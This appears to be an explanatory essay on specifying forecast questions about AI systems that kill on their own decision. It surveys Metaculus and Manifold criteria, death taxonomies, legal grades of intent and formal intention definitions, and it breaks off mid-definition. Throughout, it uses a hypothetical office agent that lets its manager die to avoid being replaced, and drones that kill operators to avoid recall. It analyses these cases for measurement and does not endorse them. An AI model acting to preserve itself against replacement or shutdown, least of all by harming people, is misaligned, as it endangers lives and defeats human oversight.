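# How to specify forecast questions about AI systems that kill on their own decision

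## What a forecast question needs and why questions about AI killings are hard to write

A forecast question is about a future event and is precise enough that people can put a probability on the answer now and check the answer later. Forecasting websites carry questions about elections, epidemics and prices, and some about whether and when an AI system will kill a person. Readers may take the resulting probability as a measure of how dangerous AI has become. The probability can measure this only if the deaths that would make the answer yes are the ones readers have in mind, and loose wording allows other deaths to count.

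Most questions have a headline of the form "Will X happen before date Y?", followed by resolution criteria, the written conditions for answering yes or no. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, compares the criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters accept them by taking part, and two people who read them carefully should understand them the same way. If the explanatory background conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. Under Metaculus' checklist for approving questions, the headline should also be no stronger and no weaker than the criteria. "Will an AI murder someone before 2030?" is too strong a headline if the criteria cover every fatal accident involving software.

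The deadline should be a calendar date, because someone who finds the question three years after it opens may count "within five years" from the wrong day. The question also needs a resolver, which is the person, panel or program that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, the site's administrators resolve all questions except a few important ones, which go to a named resolution council. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the administrators reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. Finding out why a machine killed someone will usually take longer than that.

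Some questions cannot be resolved as yes or no. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports conflict, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the criteria don't fit them. Nobody receives a score in either case. Suppose a drone kills a man. If investigators cannot establish whether the software or the pilot fired, the facts are unclear and the question is Ambiguous. If everybody agrees on what the software did but not on whether it "decided" anything, the question was badly written and will likely be annulled.

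Forecasters receive scores once the answer is known. The best-known measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses as a reference point. Metaculus instead uses a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. This matters for rare events because a forecaster who gives an AI killing a 0.1% chance, for good reasons, receives the heaviest penalty on the scale if a factory accident turns out to satisfy the question's wording.

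### Who answers the question

Metaculus users enter probabilities directly, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. On a prediction market such as Manifold, which uses play money, people instead buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability. If a share that pays one unit trades at 0.11, the market's forecast is 11%.

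The bigger difference for a question writer is who resolves the question. Anyone can open a question on Manifold, and that person also resolves it, using their own judgment if they like. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances, and only moderators or staff can cancel a question and return the stakes. *Long list of AI questions* contrasts Metaculus, where questions should be "explicit and rigorous", with Manifold's "anything goes" attitude.

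Strict wording can make a question resolve incorrectly. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it for reasons of secrecy. A question about a strike by a military AI system could easily fail for the same reason. When a writer cannot find wording that is both strict and faithful to the question's purpose, Gil thinks a trusted resolver with some latitude may do better, though forecasters then have to predict the resolver's judgment as well as the event.

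Metaculus does not allow questions about the deaths of particular individuals, and it discourages questions whose answer a person could change by doing harm. Moderators can make exceptions for matters of wide public interest. A question about AI killings would probably need an exception, and it would have to be about people in general, not named individuals.

### Six ways to get it wrong

The company Parallel's 2019–2020 guide to writing AI forecasting questions names six common failures, which its *Best practices for question writing* also lists. The examples below show each failure in a question about an AI killing.

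| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A term has several meanings | "Will an autonomous AI kill someone?" leaves open whether a car that keeps its own lane is autonomous. |
| Underspecification | The criteria give no instruction for some possible outcome | The criteria require an official report that blames the AI system, and two official reports disagree. |
| Spurious resolution | An event satisfies the wording but not the purpose | A question about rogue AI agents resolves yes because a welding robot crushes a mechanic. |
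| Trivial pathway | Most of the uncertainty lies in an unrelated cause | The answer depends on whether one army publishes its drone logs, whatever the drones do. |
| Failed parameter tuning | The writer picks a number that leaves little to be unsure about | "Will AI agents deliberately kill a million people in 2027?" gets nearly the same answer from everyone, while a threshold of one death might not. |
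| Incentive incompatibility | The best-scoring answer differs from the honest one | A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030 enters 1%, since nobody would be left to collect on the higher figure. |

Parallel illustrates spurious resolution with a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea, which several states contest, would kill anyone. The question would resolve yes if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone. The writer meant to ask about hostile acts but forgot to require them. Questions about AI killings are open to the same mistake on a much larger scale, because machines kill people by accident far more often than on purpose.

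If a question also counts accidents, forecasters will include them in their estimates, and the published forecast will be misleading even before anything has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that an AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal) will deliberately kill someone before the deadline, and a 90% chance that a self-driving car will kill a pedestrian in the same period. If the two are independent, her answer to a question that covers both is 1 − (0.99 × 0.10), or 90.1%. If she then learns something alarming about AI agents and doubles the first figure to 2%, her answer rises only to 90.2%. The risk that readers wanted to know about has doubled in her estimate, but the forecast they see has risen by 0.1 percentage points.

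A question on Manifold asks whether an AI system will be blamed for at least 1,000 deaths. In December 2025 its creator clarified that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would add up toward the total if people blamed the AI system for them, even if the fleet was statistically safer than human drivers. The question's price is therefore partly a forecast of deaths in self-driving car crashes. Another Manifold question asks whether more than a year will pass between the hundredth "agentic" death from AI and a catastrophe that kills a billion people. A trader asked whether a hundred deaths from the errors of AI medical assistants would count as "agentic" or whether an AI had to do something like blow up an office building, and the question's title is compatible with either reading.

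### An attempt to define the terms once

Parallel also tried to spare writers some of this work. Its *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) introduces the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a free collection of definitions. A writer can adopt a definition by adding a tag with a version number to a question, so that later revisions to the definition don't change what forecasters were asked. Each entry has a definition followed by examples and non-examples. For instance, a job is "automatable" if a machine can outperform the median employee with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. As of 2019, elevator operator was an example and ambulance driver was a non-example.

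According to Parallel, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber created the Dictionary with Metaculus users, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded it. The project now looks dormant, although an undated note on its site describes David Manheim as developing it further. Version 0.3.0, which was current when the creators announced the Dictionary, was still the latest release on the site in October 2025, and Parallel's *Guidelines* there describe it as "not yet stable". The format is still worth copying, especially the non-examples, but question writers can't count on the definitions being kept up to date.

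Parallel's *Open Problems* also describes an unsolved problem: how to handle big, vague, important words, with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as the main example. It offers four options: number the different senses, settle on a single definition, drop the word in favour of several narrower ones, or arrange related terms in a tree. In a question about AI killings, "decide" is such a word, and replacing it with narrower ones seems the best option. People have strong and conflicting intuitions about whether machines decide things, and a definition in the fine print is unlikely to change them.

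### Two headlines and two tests

On a broad reading of "AI", the answer to "Will an AI kill someone?" has been yes for a long time, because industrial robots have killed factory workers and self-driving cars have killed pedestrians. A Metaculus question had the same defect. It was about whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so when the question opened, but the writer did not know, and the question resolved Ambiguous. A writer could avoid this problem by counting only deaths after the opening date, but forecasters would then be predicting accidents on roads and in factories.

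A second headline, "Will an AI decide to kill someone?", excludes accidents only if "decide" means more than selecting one action from among alternatives. A car's software compares several paths and selects one that runs into a cyclist. A missile picks one ship out of a group and sinks it. An AI agent doing office work finds out that a manager plans to replace it and cancels the emergency call that would have saved his life. In each case a person died and the software decided in that minimal sense. Few people who worry about AI deciding to kill have the car in mind, and they may well disagree about whether the missile counts.

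For headlines like this one, Metaculus recommends a check that it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The check is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitely if the question's criteria came true. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that does poorly on this check is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", which is close to what people seem to mean by an AI deciding to kill. The clairvoyant may see everything the machine does and still not know how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. In such cases, Metaculus advises replacing the question with several specific propositions that somebody can test.

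For killings, two such propositions separate the cases that "decide" runs together.

1. Did the system intend the death? It did if it acted in order to bring the death about, whether as its goal or as a means to its goal. A death that played no part in why the system acted is a side-effect death, even if the system foresaw it.
2. Did the aim to kill come from the system or from a human? If a human gave the system a task whose intended outcome was someone's death, the aim came from the human, however freely the system chose the target, the moment and the method. If the system intended the death and no human asked for it or authorised it, the aim came from the system, and the death is an AI-originated killing.

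The cyclist's death fails the first test, assuming the car's only goal was to reach its destination. The missile passes the first test but fails the second, since a navy launched it to sink ships and kill their crews. Only the office agent passes both, because the manager's death was its means of staying in place and nobody had asked for it.

These tests are narrower than the question the clairvoyant would struggle to answer, because they concern a single aim (this death) and not an AI system's goals in general. Orders, prompts and mission files can often settle whether a human asked for a death. It is harder to tell whether the system acted in order to cause the death, because two systems can do the same thing for different reasons.

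Some Manifold questions already use parts of both tests. The rules of *Will an AI model kill*, which is about deaths of US citizens and residents by the end of 2024, exclude deaths from malfunctioning software, which is a rough version of the first test, but they count murders in which a person uses a model as a tool. The creator of *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* said that a disaster would count even if a human instructed the AI to cause it, so the question could resolve yes when the AI only followed instructions. By contrast, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes deaths that result from human decisions.

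Of these questions, the one that seems closest to an AI that kills on its own decision is Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?*, with a market probability of 11%. Its criteria require that the AI system identify the target and carry out the strike with no human giving the final command. A strike would meet these criteria even if a commander had sent the system to kill enemy soldiers and let it choose which ones. The 11% is therefore mostly a forecast of how much armies will delegate to such systems and how much of that they will let reporters confirm.

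## Choosing which AI-related deaths the question covers

The two tests identify AI-originated killings, but a question writer may have good reasons to count other deaths. A question about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, needs to count killings that no human asked for. A question about the spread of autonomous weapons needs instead to count people who die because a system did what a commander sent it to do. A question about product safety needs to count deaths caused by failures of cars, medical devices or chatbots.

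If one question mixes these purposes, its probability may fall because a war has ended. Someone who uses the probability to measure AI misalignment will then conclude that AI systems have become more obedient.

### Six ways an AI system can figure in a death

| Kind of death | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The system fails to do what its makers built it to do. | A warehouse robot mistakes a worker for a box and crushes him. |
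| Side effect | The system works as built, and the death plays no part in why it acts. | An agent with the job of cutting a building's electricity bill switches off a circuit that powers a patient's ventilator. |
| Advice or information | A person who already means to kill gets help from the system. | A poisoner asks a chatbot about doses. |
| Persuasion | The system's words lead a person to kill. | A chatbot tells a troubled user that his father deserves to die, and he kills him. |
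| Assigned lethal task | A human gives the system a task whose intended outcome is someone's death. | An army sends a drone to find and kill enemy soldiers. |
| AI-originated killing | The system acts to bring about a death that no human asked for or authorised. | An office agent cancels an emergency call so that the manager who planned to replace it dies. |

Malfunction deaths are also side-effect deaths as defined earlier, but they have their own row because the remedy differs. Engineers can replace a faulty sensor, but they have to redesign a system that kills while working as designed.

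Advice or persuasion from an AI can lead to a death, whatever the AI's aim. If a chatbot persuades a man to kill his father because it aims to bring about the father's death, and nobody asked it to, the killing originated with the AI even though a human carried it out. A question that excludes all persuasion would miss this case. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech and colleagues, 2023), which also circulates as *Long list of AI questions*, avoids the problem by specifying the aim. It includes an item about an AI that persuades a human to commit a crime "in order to further the AI's purposes".

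Question writers need to decide separately whether to count suicides. A question about product safety should probably count a suicide that a chatbot encouraged, while a question about killing could reasonably leave suicides out. However, a system that talked someone into suicide to get rid of them would pass both tests.

The recorded incidents are spread very unevenly across the six kinds. For *Death by AI* (April 2026), Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents and found more than 50 that involved robots. Well over 30 of these were accidents with autonomous vehicles, and about 15 involved military uses. In almost all the military incidents, a human operator made the decision to attack. The search also found two suicides that people linked to chatbots, and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II by a man whom a chatbot had encouraged.

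Tuovinen calls the results tentative, and the robot figure overstates AI's part in these deaths. Many industrial robots run on traditional programming, surgeons control surgical robots remotely, and in many of the Tesla crashes it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. None of the survey's five categories is for killings that an AI system originated, and Tuovinen assumes that today's systems have no intentions.

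### Two published definitions

A question writer could use an existing classification, the best known of which is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and sorts them by cause and by subject. Its causal taxonomy covers entity (whether an AI system or a human made the decision or took the action), intent (whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal") and timing (whether the risk arises before or after deployment).

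The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition is too broad for questions about killing. Suppose the agent that cuts the electricity bill predicts that the ventilator will stop and switches off the circuit anyway. The death seems to count as intentional because the agent expected it, even though the agent would have done the same with nobody on the ventilator. The first test treats this as a side-effect death.

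The taxonomy also has no category for the second test. A drone that selects and kills an enemy soldier on orders and an office agent that kills its manager unprompted can get the same three labels: AI, intentional, post-deployment. The repository's other taxonomy, which sorts risks by subject, separates such cases better. It puts weapons under malicious actors, malfunctions under "lack of capability or robustness", and misaligned systems under a heading about AI pursuing its own goals. But that heading also covers AI systems that act in conflict with "ethical standards", so a drone that obeys an order to massacre villagers could arguably fit there.

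The taxonomy's timing category matters here. A question about misaligned AI should count a death even if the model kills someone during a test before its release. Such a death is pre-deployment, so a question limited to deployed systems would exclude it.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* used a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database, and the share labelled intentional has been rising. This is weak evidence about what AI systems intend, because the share of incidents involving fraud and scams has also grown, and in most scams the intention is presumably a person's.

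The other candidate is the definition of "Killer AI" in *On Defining "Killer AI"* (Summers and Coronado, 2023), written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. It covers AI that "either by design or by circumstance, directly lead[s] to physical harm or death". Because "by circumstance" includes almost everything, only the word "directly" narrows the definition. The paper's examples include a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and one that someone uses to deliver a bomb.

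For robots, cars and weapons, Summers and Coronado think the answer is obvious, because the machine acts on the world itself. For software they propose counting the human "reactions" between its output and the harm. A reaction is a step that needs somebody's decision, depends on the step before it and makes the next one possible. They work through two cases:

- Molly Russell was a British girl who took her own life in 2017 after social media algorithms had shown her content that romanticized suicide. One reaction, her own act, separates the output from the death.
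- In an experiment, a researcher turned a drug-discovery algorithm to finding toxic compounds, and it listed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Two reactions separate the list from any deaths, because someone has to make the weapon and someone has to release it.

Summers and Coronado consider an AI system directly responsible if the number of reactions is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the harm, from injury to one or a few people up to death for many. They don't give a number for the threshold. They want a group of developers, academics and legislators to judge the severity case by case. This may work for regulators, but a forecaster can't know what counts.

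The method counts the steps between an AI system and a death without considering the system's aims, which is a more serious problem for a question about misaligned AI. Suppose an AI agent decides to kill someone and hires one person to buy poison, another to put it in a bottle and a third to deliver the bottle. The agent may not count as responsible, because three human reactions come between its decision and the death. Yet a recommendation algorithm with no aim to harm anyone counts as directly responsible for a suicide one step away.

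Question writers can also narrow "cause" by asking who was at fault. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* counts deaths for which a self-driving car is to blame, and the collapse of a bridge that an AI designed if no human reviewed the design. This approach suits questions about product safety, where courts and regulators will be arguing about fault anyway, but it doesn't distinguish a fatal design error from a deliberate killing.

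### What seven questions count

Six published questions and one item from the list by Mathers and colleagues show how writers have drawn these lines. Four of the questions appeared earlier: the Manifold markets on an AI model killing a US resident, on $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, and on a rogue AI causing a million deaths, and Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*. The other two are Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* and Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. The table takes the Metaculus criteria from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong forum post that compares forecasts.

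| Question | What it counts | What it leaves out | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathers and colleagues: first year in which an AI causes over 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 deaths | Any deaths an AI causes, whether or not a human instructed it | Deaths in a war | None (the list contains only questions) |
| Manifold: AI model kills a US citizen or resident by the end of 2024 | Direct killing; persuading someone to kill another person; giving a killer information that was otherwise out of reach | Suicide; malfunction; information the killer could have found elsewhere; causing someone not to attempt a rescue | 8%, 17 traders, while the market was open |
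| Manifold: AI safety incidents in 2025 | Separate answers for vehicles, military equipment, factory and medical equipment, crimes planned with language models, and misaligned agents | A weapon killing its intended target; operator error | 24 May 2025, 27 traders: 77% for a deadly crash with a driver present, 56% for military equipment, 47% for a serious incident due to a misaligned agent |
| Manifold: AI blamed for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | Accidents, weapons, suicides that are part of the incident | Systems not yet deployed; deaths due solely to human error; diffuse effects without a countable toll | 1 February 2026, 6 traders: 73% |
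| Manifold: $1 billion in losses or 100 lives | AI plane crashes; military strikes the operators did not intend; a chatbot persuading 100 people to kill themselves | Ordinary software bugs; simple narrow models; totals across several incidents | 30 October 2025, 71 traders: 25% by the end of 2026, 71% by the end of 2030 |
| Manifold: rogue AI causes a million deaths | Deaths from unexpected actions, added up across systems within 365 days | Risks the operators knew about and ignored; human decisions, including war | 7 February 2026, 8 traders: 3% before 2030, 36% before 2050 |
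| Metaculus: AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | Events in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly | Disasters a human ordered; human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system | October 2025, 141 forecasters: 80% |

The Manifold question on $1 billion or 100 lives and the Metaculus question on malfunction have the same thresholds, but they can give opposite answers about the same event. A trader asked the Manifold creator about a case in which humans failed to check on an AI although their contract required it, and the creator called this "a clear YES". On Metaculus, that failure seems to be the kind of negligence that rules an event out. A disaster also counts on Manifold but not on Metaculus if a human tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the system.

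Both questions can resolve yes without any deaths, so neither forecast is the probability that AI will kill a hundred people. On Manifold, each death adds $10 million to the total, so the question could resolve yes after 40 deaths and $600 million of property damage, or after a cyberattack that costs $1 billion and hurts nobody.

The market on 1,000 deaths has contradictory rules. Its criteria require one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents", but the creator's clarification about self-driving cars allows deaths from separate crashes over the years to count toward the total. The first trader to comment bought yes shares because they thought AI weapons in Ukraine would probably kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. The market would then resolve yes because armies had used weapons as intended.

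Some questions specify even less. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* has almost no resolution details. One commenter thought the most likely route was a person using AI to build a pandemic, and wondered whether that would "even count". The market had 7 traders and stood at 5%. The market on a US resident does cover people who kill using information from an AI. The information counts if the creator judges that, more likely than not, the killer could not have killed without it.

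### How much the forecasts mean

Most of the Manifold forecasts in the table are weak evidence because they come from so few people. With 6 or 8 traders, one confident buyer can move the price a long way, and other people may not bother to correct it. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gives an example from a series of Manifold questions about disasters before 2029. Traders put the chance of an AI killing at least 10,000 people at 56% and the chance of it killing at least 1,000 at 55%. The higher death toll can't be more likely, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each of these markets had fewer than 15 traders.

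The same caution applies to the market on a million deaths. Its prices imply a 78% chance that a rogue AI kills a million people before 2100, but it has only 8 traders, and the deadline is so distant that few of them can expect to collect.

The Metaculus figure comes from more people and has been fairly stable. When 135 forecasters had answered, the median was 75% and the mean 64.1%, so a minority must have given much lower figures. They may have expected fewer disasters or taken the exclusion for negligence more seriously. The later figure of 80% appeared beside another Metaculus question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), as did a figure of 40% from 41 forecasters for a malfunction that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The infrastructure question asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to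 an AI cyberattack before 2025. Its 84 forecasters put the chance at about 1%, and it resolved no.

The forecasts for the markets on 2024 and 2025 were made before the markets' deadlines, so they show only what traders expected. The 2025 market is still the most useful example for a question writer because it gives each kind of incident its own probability. A trader who thought a deadly car crash was nearly certain could bet accordingly without affecting the probability for misaligned agents. That probability covers more than deaths, though, because the market's definition of a "serious incident" also includes a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage.

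### Exclusions that backfire

Most of these exclusions have a sensible purpose, but several also remove the deaths that people worried about misaligned AI have in mind.

Mathers and colleagues count deaths only "outside of a war", presumably so that ordinary military use of AI doesn't settle the question. But this would exclude a wartime case in which an AI system controlling a group of drones kills its own side's operators to stop them from recalling it, no matter how many people died. Few events would be better evidence of a misaligned system. Another item on the list covers reports of an AI soldier deserting, but a soldier can desert without killing anyone. The wording also includes deaths that the writer probably meant to exclude, because a government that uses autonomous drones to kill 1,000 of its citizens in peacetime has not necessarily started a war.

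A better exclusion would leave out deaths that a human assigned the system to cause, whether in war or in peace. Mathers and colleagues already make a similar distinction in other items. They ask when an AI will first hack into computers to form a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and then when an AI will first do so without a human having instructed it. They also add "without being instructed" to items on an AI stealing money and spreading copies of itself. The item on deaths has no such version, although it seems to need one more than the botnet item does.

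The question about a million deaths requires that the AI's actions be "not reasonably predictable by its operators". Suppose a company's safety tests show that its model will sometimes let a person die to avoid a shutdown, but the company releases the model anyway and it kills people in this way. The deaths don't count, because the operators knew of the risk. Fewer killings can qualify as researchers document the danger better, so a forecaster may have to lower her probability in response to more warnings. Metaculus' exclusion for negligence has a similar effect, since after almost any disaster somebody will turn out to have monitored the system badly. The second test avoids this problem, because operators can know that a system might kill without telling it to.

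The market on a US resident does not resolve yes if a model "convinces or causes a person to refrain from saving another person". The creator flagged this clause as possibly counterintuitive, and may have added it to avoid arguments about deaths that somebody could have prevented. But the office agent that cancels the emergency call kills its manager by stopping a rescue, so on a natural reading the clause excludes the clearest AI-originated killing among the examples so far.

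The 2025 market has two clauses of this kind. For military equipment, it excludes a "system killing its intended target", which could mean the target intended by the operators or the one selected by the system. On the second reading, a drone that selects its own commander and kills him wouldn't count. The question on $1 billion or 100 lives is worded better because it counts strikes "unintended by its operators", but this also includes a strike by a drone that mistakes a wedding for a convoy.

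For misaligned agents, somebody must unambiguously demonstrate that the system acted "maliciously and intentionally", in pursuit of goals beyond those its user or developers intended. The question's creator set this strict standard to avoid resolving on rumours. One commenter thought nothing would ever meet it, and that a negative answer would "say more about the resolver than the question". The word "maliciously" makes the standard even harder to meet, since the office agent needs no ill will toward the manager.

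Loose wording can also make a question too broad. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers incidents that cause more than $100 million in damages in 2026, and it stood at 25% with 26 traders on 9 May 2026. It counts a system that works in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. The first condition is enough by itself, and every expensive software bug meets it. A question about deaths with the same definition would count the death caused by the warehouse robot that mistook a man for a box.

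## Testing whether the system intended the death

The first test sorts deaths by the system's reason for acting. Criminal courts sort killings by people in a similar way, and their categories are a good place to start. But simply borrowing the word "intentional" from them will cause problems for a question writer.

### Grades of intent in criminal law

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for US legislatures, has four grades of culpability.

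| Grade | The person who causes a death | What an AI system might do |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | has the death as a "conscious object" | An office agent cancels an emergency call so that the manager dies. |
| Knowingly | is aware that the death is "practically certain" to follow | An agent cuts the ventilation to an occupied vault to save power, after predicting that the people inside will suffocate. |
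| Recklessly | "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of death | A delivery van speeds past a school after estimating a 2% chance of hitting a child. |
| Negligently | should be aware of such a risk but isn't | The van speeds past the school because its software doesn't recognize children. |

The Code isn't law, but it influenced provisions in the 25 states that *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* uses the same four words.

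Only the first row passes the first test. The other three rows describe side-effect deaths, and people will argue about the second. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, discusses a standard legal example in which a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. An English jury may find that he intended to kill them, because English law lets jurors infer intention when death was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Under the Model Penal Code, "intentionally" means purposely, so he killed them knowingly but not intentionally. A question about deaths that are "intentional under criminal law" could therefore get different answers under English law and the Model Penal Code.

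Separating the first two rows is useful because only one of the two agents has a reason to make sure someone dies. If the agent that cuts the ventilation finds a better way to save power, the people in the vault are safe. The office agent benefits from the manager's death, so if someone sends the emergency call by another route, it has a reason to block that route too. A writer who also wants to count deaths like those in the vault can add a second question that uses the Code's "practically certain" wording.

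A question can copy two other rules from the law. The first is that, under the Code, a conditional purpose in most cases still counts as a purpose. Ashton describes a carjacker who argued that he had no intent to kill because he would have killed only drivers who kept their keys, and the US Supreme Court rejected the defence. By the same reasoning, an agent that will kill only if somebody tries to replace it can still intend the death. The second rule is that a killer can intend a death that is unlikely to result, as when an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss.

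Philosophers draw the same distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers who kill equally many civilians. The terror bomber kills them to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber foresees their deaths when he attacks a military target. A forecast question needs the distinction but not the moral conclusion. The philosopher Michael Bratman, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, treats the difference between intending a means and expecting a side effect as ordinary psychology.

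Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman. If he does it to save five people, we tend to call the workman's death a side effect, but if he does it to save a rare wildflower, we may say he intended it. A resolver who thinks a company behaved disgracefully may similarly be tempted to find that its AI meant to kill, which is a good reason to want a more mechanical test.

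### An agent, a van and a drone

Suppose an office agent gains 10 units of utility (a measure of how much it values an outcome) if an executive dies before he can replace it. The executive collapses and a sensor sends out an emergency alert. Cancelling the alert itself lowers the agent's utility by 1 and raises the chance of death from 0.1 to 0.9. The expected utility of cancelling is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and that of leaving the alert alone is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent cancels. The numbers are invented, but safety researchers have put commercial models in a similar position.

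To test whether the death was the agent's reason for cancelling, suppose the executive is certain to die whether or not the agent cancels the alert. Cancelling is now worth 10 − 1 = 9 and leaving the alert alone is worth 10, so the agent stops cancelling. The only change was that its action no longer affected whether he died, so the death was its reason for cancelling.

Suppose a delivery van gains 3 by speeding and assigns deaths a value of 0. It speeds and kills a pedestrian. If the pedestrian had been certain to die anyway, speeding would still be worth 3 and driving slowly 0, so the van would still speed, which makes the death a side effect.

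The size of the risk doesn't matter. If cancelling had raised the executive's chance of death only from 0.1 to 0.3, cancelling would still be worth 2 against 1, and the death would still be the agent's reason.

A drone on a mission can have the same values as the office agent, with 10 for a dead target and -1 for using the missile. It fires, but it would not if the target were certain to die anyway. By this test the drone intends the death as the office agent does, and only the second test can distinguish them.

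### The formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this kind of comparison into a definition. They describe the world with a causal model, which is a set of variables (whether the alert goes out, whether the executive dies) and equations for how some of them depend on others. In slightly simplified notation, the symbols are:

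- a is the action that the agent took, and a′ is an alternative. REF(a), the reference set, contains the alternatives that count for the comparison.
- s is a causal setting, which is a causal model plus the background facts that the model takes as given. K is the set of settings that the agent considers possible, and Pr(s) is the probability that it gives to s before it acts.
- u(s, a) is the agent's utility if it does a in setting s.
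- O is the set of outcome variables in question, and O′ is a set that contains O and possibly other outcomes.
- u(s, a′ | O′ₐ) is the agent's utility if it does a′ in setting s while the variables in O′ keep the values that a would have given them.

The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set O′ that meets two conditions:

(a) Σ Pr(s) · u(s, a) ≤ max Σ Pr(s) · u(s, a′ | O′ₐ)

(b) Σ Pr(s) · u(s, a) > max Σ Pr(s) · u(s, a′ | O\*ₐ), for every strict subset O\* of O′

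Each sum runs over all settings s in K, and each maximum over all alternatives a′ in REF(a). Condition (a) means that once the outcomes in O′ are guaranteed, some alternative is at least as good as what the agent did. Condition (b) means that O′ contains no unnecessary outcomes, which excludes side effects.

The office agent faces one of three settings: the executive dies whatever the agent does (probability 0.1), dies only if the agent cancels the alert (0.8), or survives either way (0.1). The left side of (a) is the value of cancelling, which is 8. The right side is the value of leaving the alert alone when the executive still dies in every setting where he would die if the agent cancelled it. That value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so condition (a) holds. If O′ is empty, leaving the alert alone is worth only 1, so condition (b) holds too. For the van, the left side of (a) is 3 and the right side is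 0 if only the pedestrian's death stays fixed, so (a) fails.

This establishes only that the agent cared whether the executive lived or died. A surgeon operating on a dying patient also cares whether the patient lives or dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to *bring about* an outcome if it intends to affect the variable, considers the outcome possible, and expects no other possible value of the variable to give it more utility. By this definition, the office agent intended the executive's death, and the surgeon intends the patient's survival.

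The larger set O′ covers agents that have more than one reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example is Louis, who gains from the deaths of two people and would plant a bomb to kill either of them. Suppose that cancelling the alert also earns the office agent 3 for clearing its queue. Cancelling is now worth 11. Leaving the alert alone is worth 9 if the death is held fixed, 4 if the cleared queue is, and 12 if both are. Only the two outcomes together satisfy condition (a), so the agent intended both. If the executive were certain to die, the agent would still cancel, by 12 to 10. An investigator who tested only that case would wrongly conclude that the death was a side effect.

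The verdict can also depend on the reference set, REF(a). Suppose a military system chooses between two missiles that would both kill the target. If REF(a) contains only firing the other missile, the death does not count among the system's reasons, because both options lead to it. A question should name the comparison, and the natural one is making no attack.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in the step from affecting an outcome to bringing it about. The 2018 definition can classify an agent as intending something it has no influence over, and as not intending the thing that was plainly its reason for acting. Their example is a recommendation algorithm that gains when a user keeps watching, and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app on, which the algorithm can't cause. Under the definition, it intends the user to "watch"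 only when the user is asleep.

Their own definition therefore looks at particular settings. The agent follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing its decision from what it observes, and π̂ is another policy in the reference set. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if:

1. There is a set of variables Y that contains O, and for each variable V in Y a set of settings w(V), such that e belongs to w(V) for every V in O.
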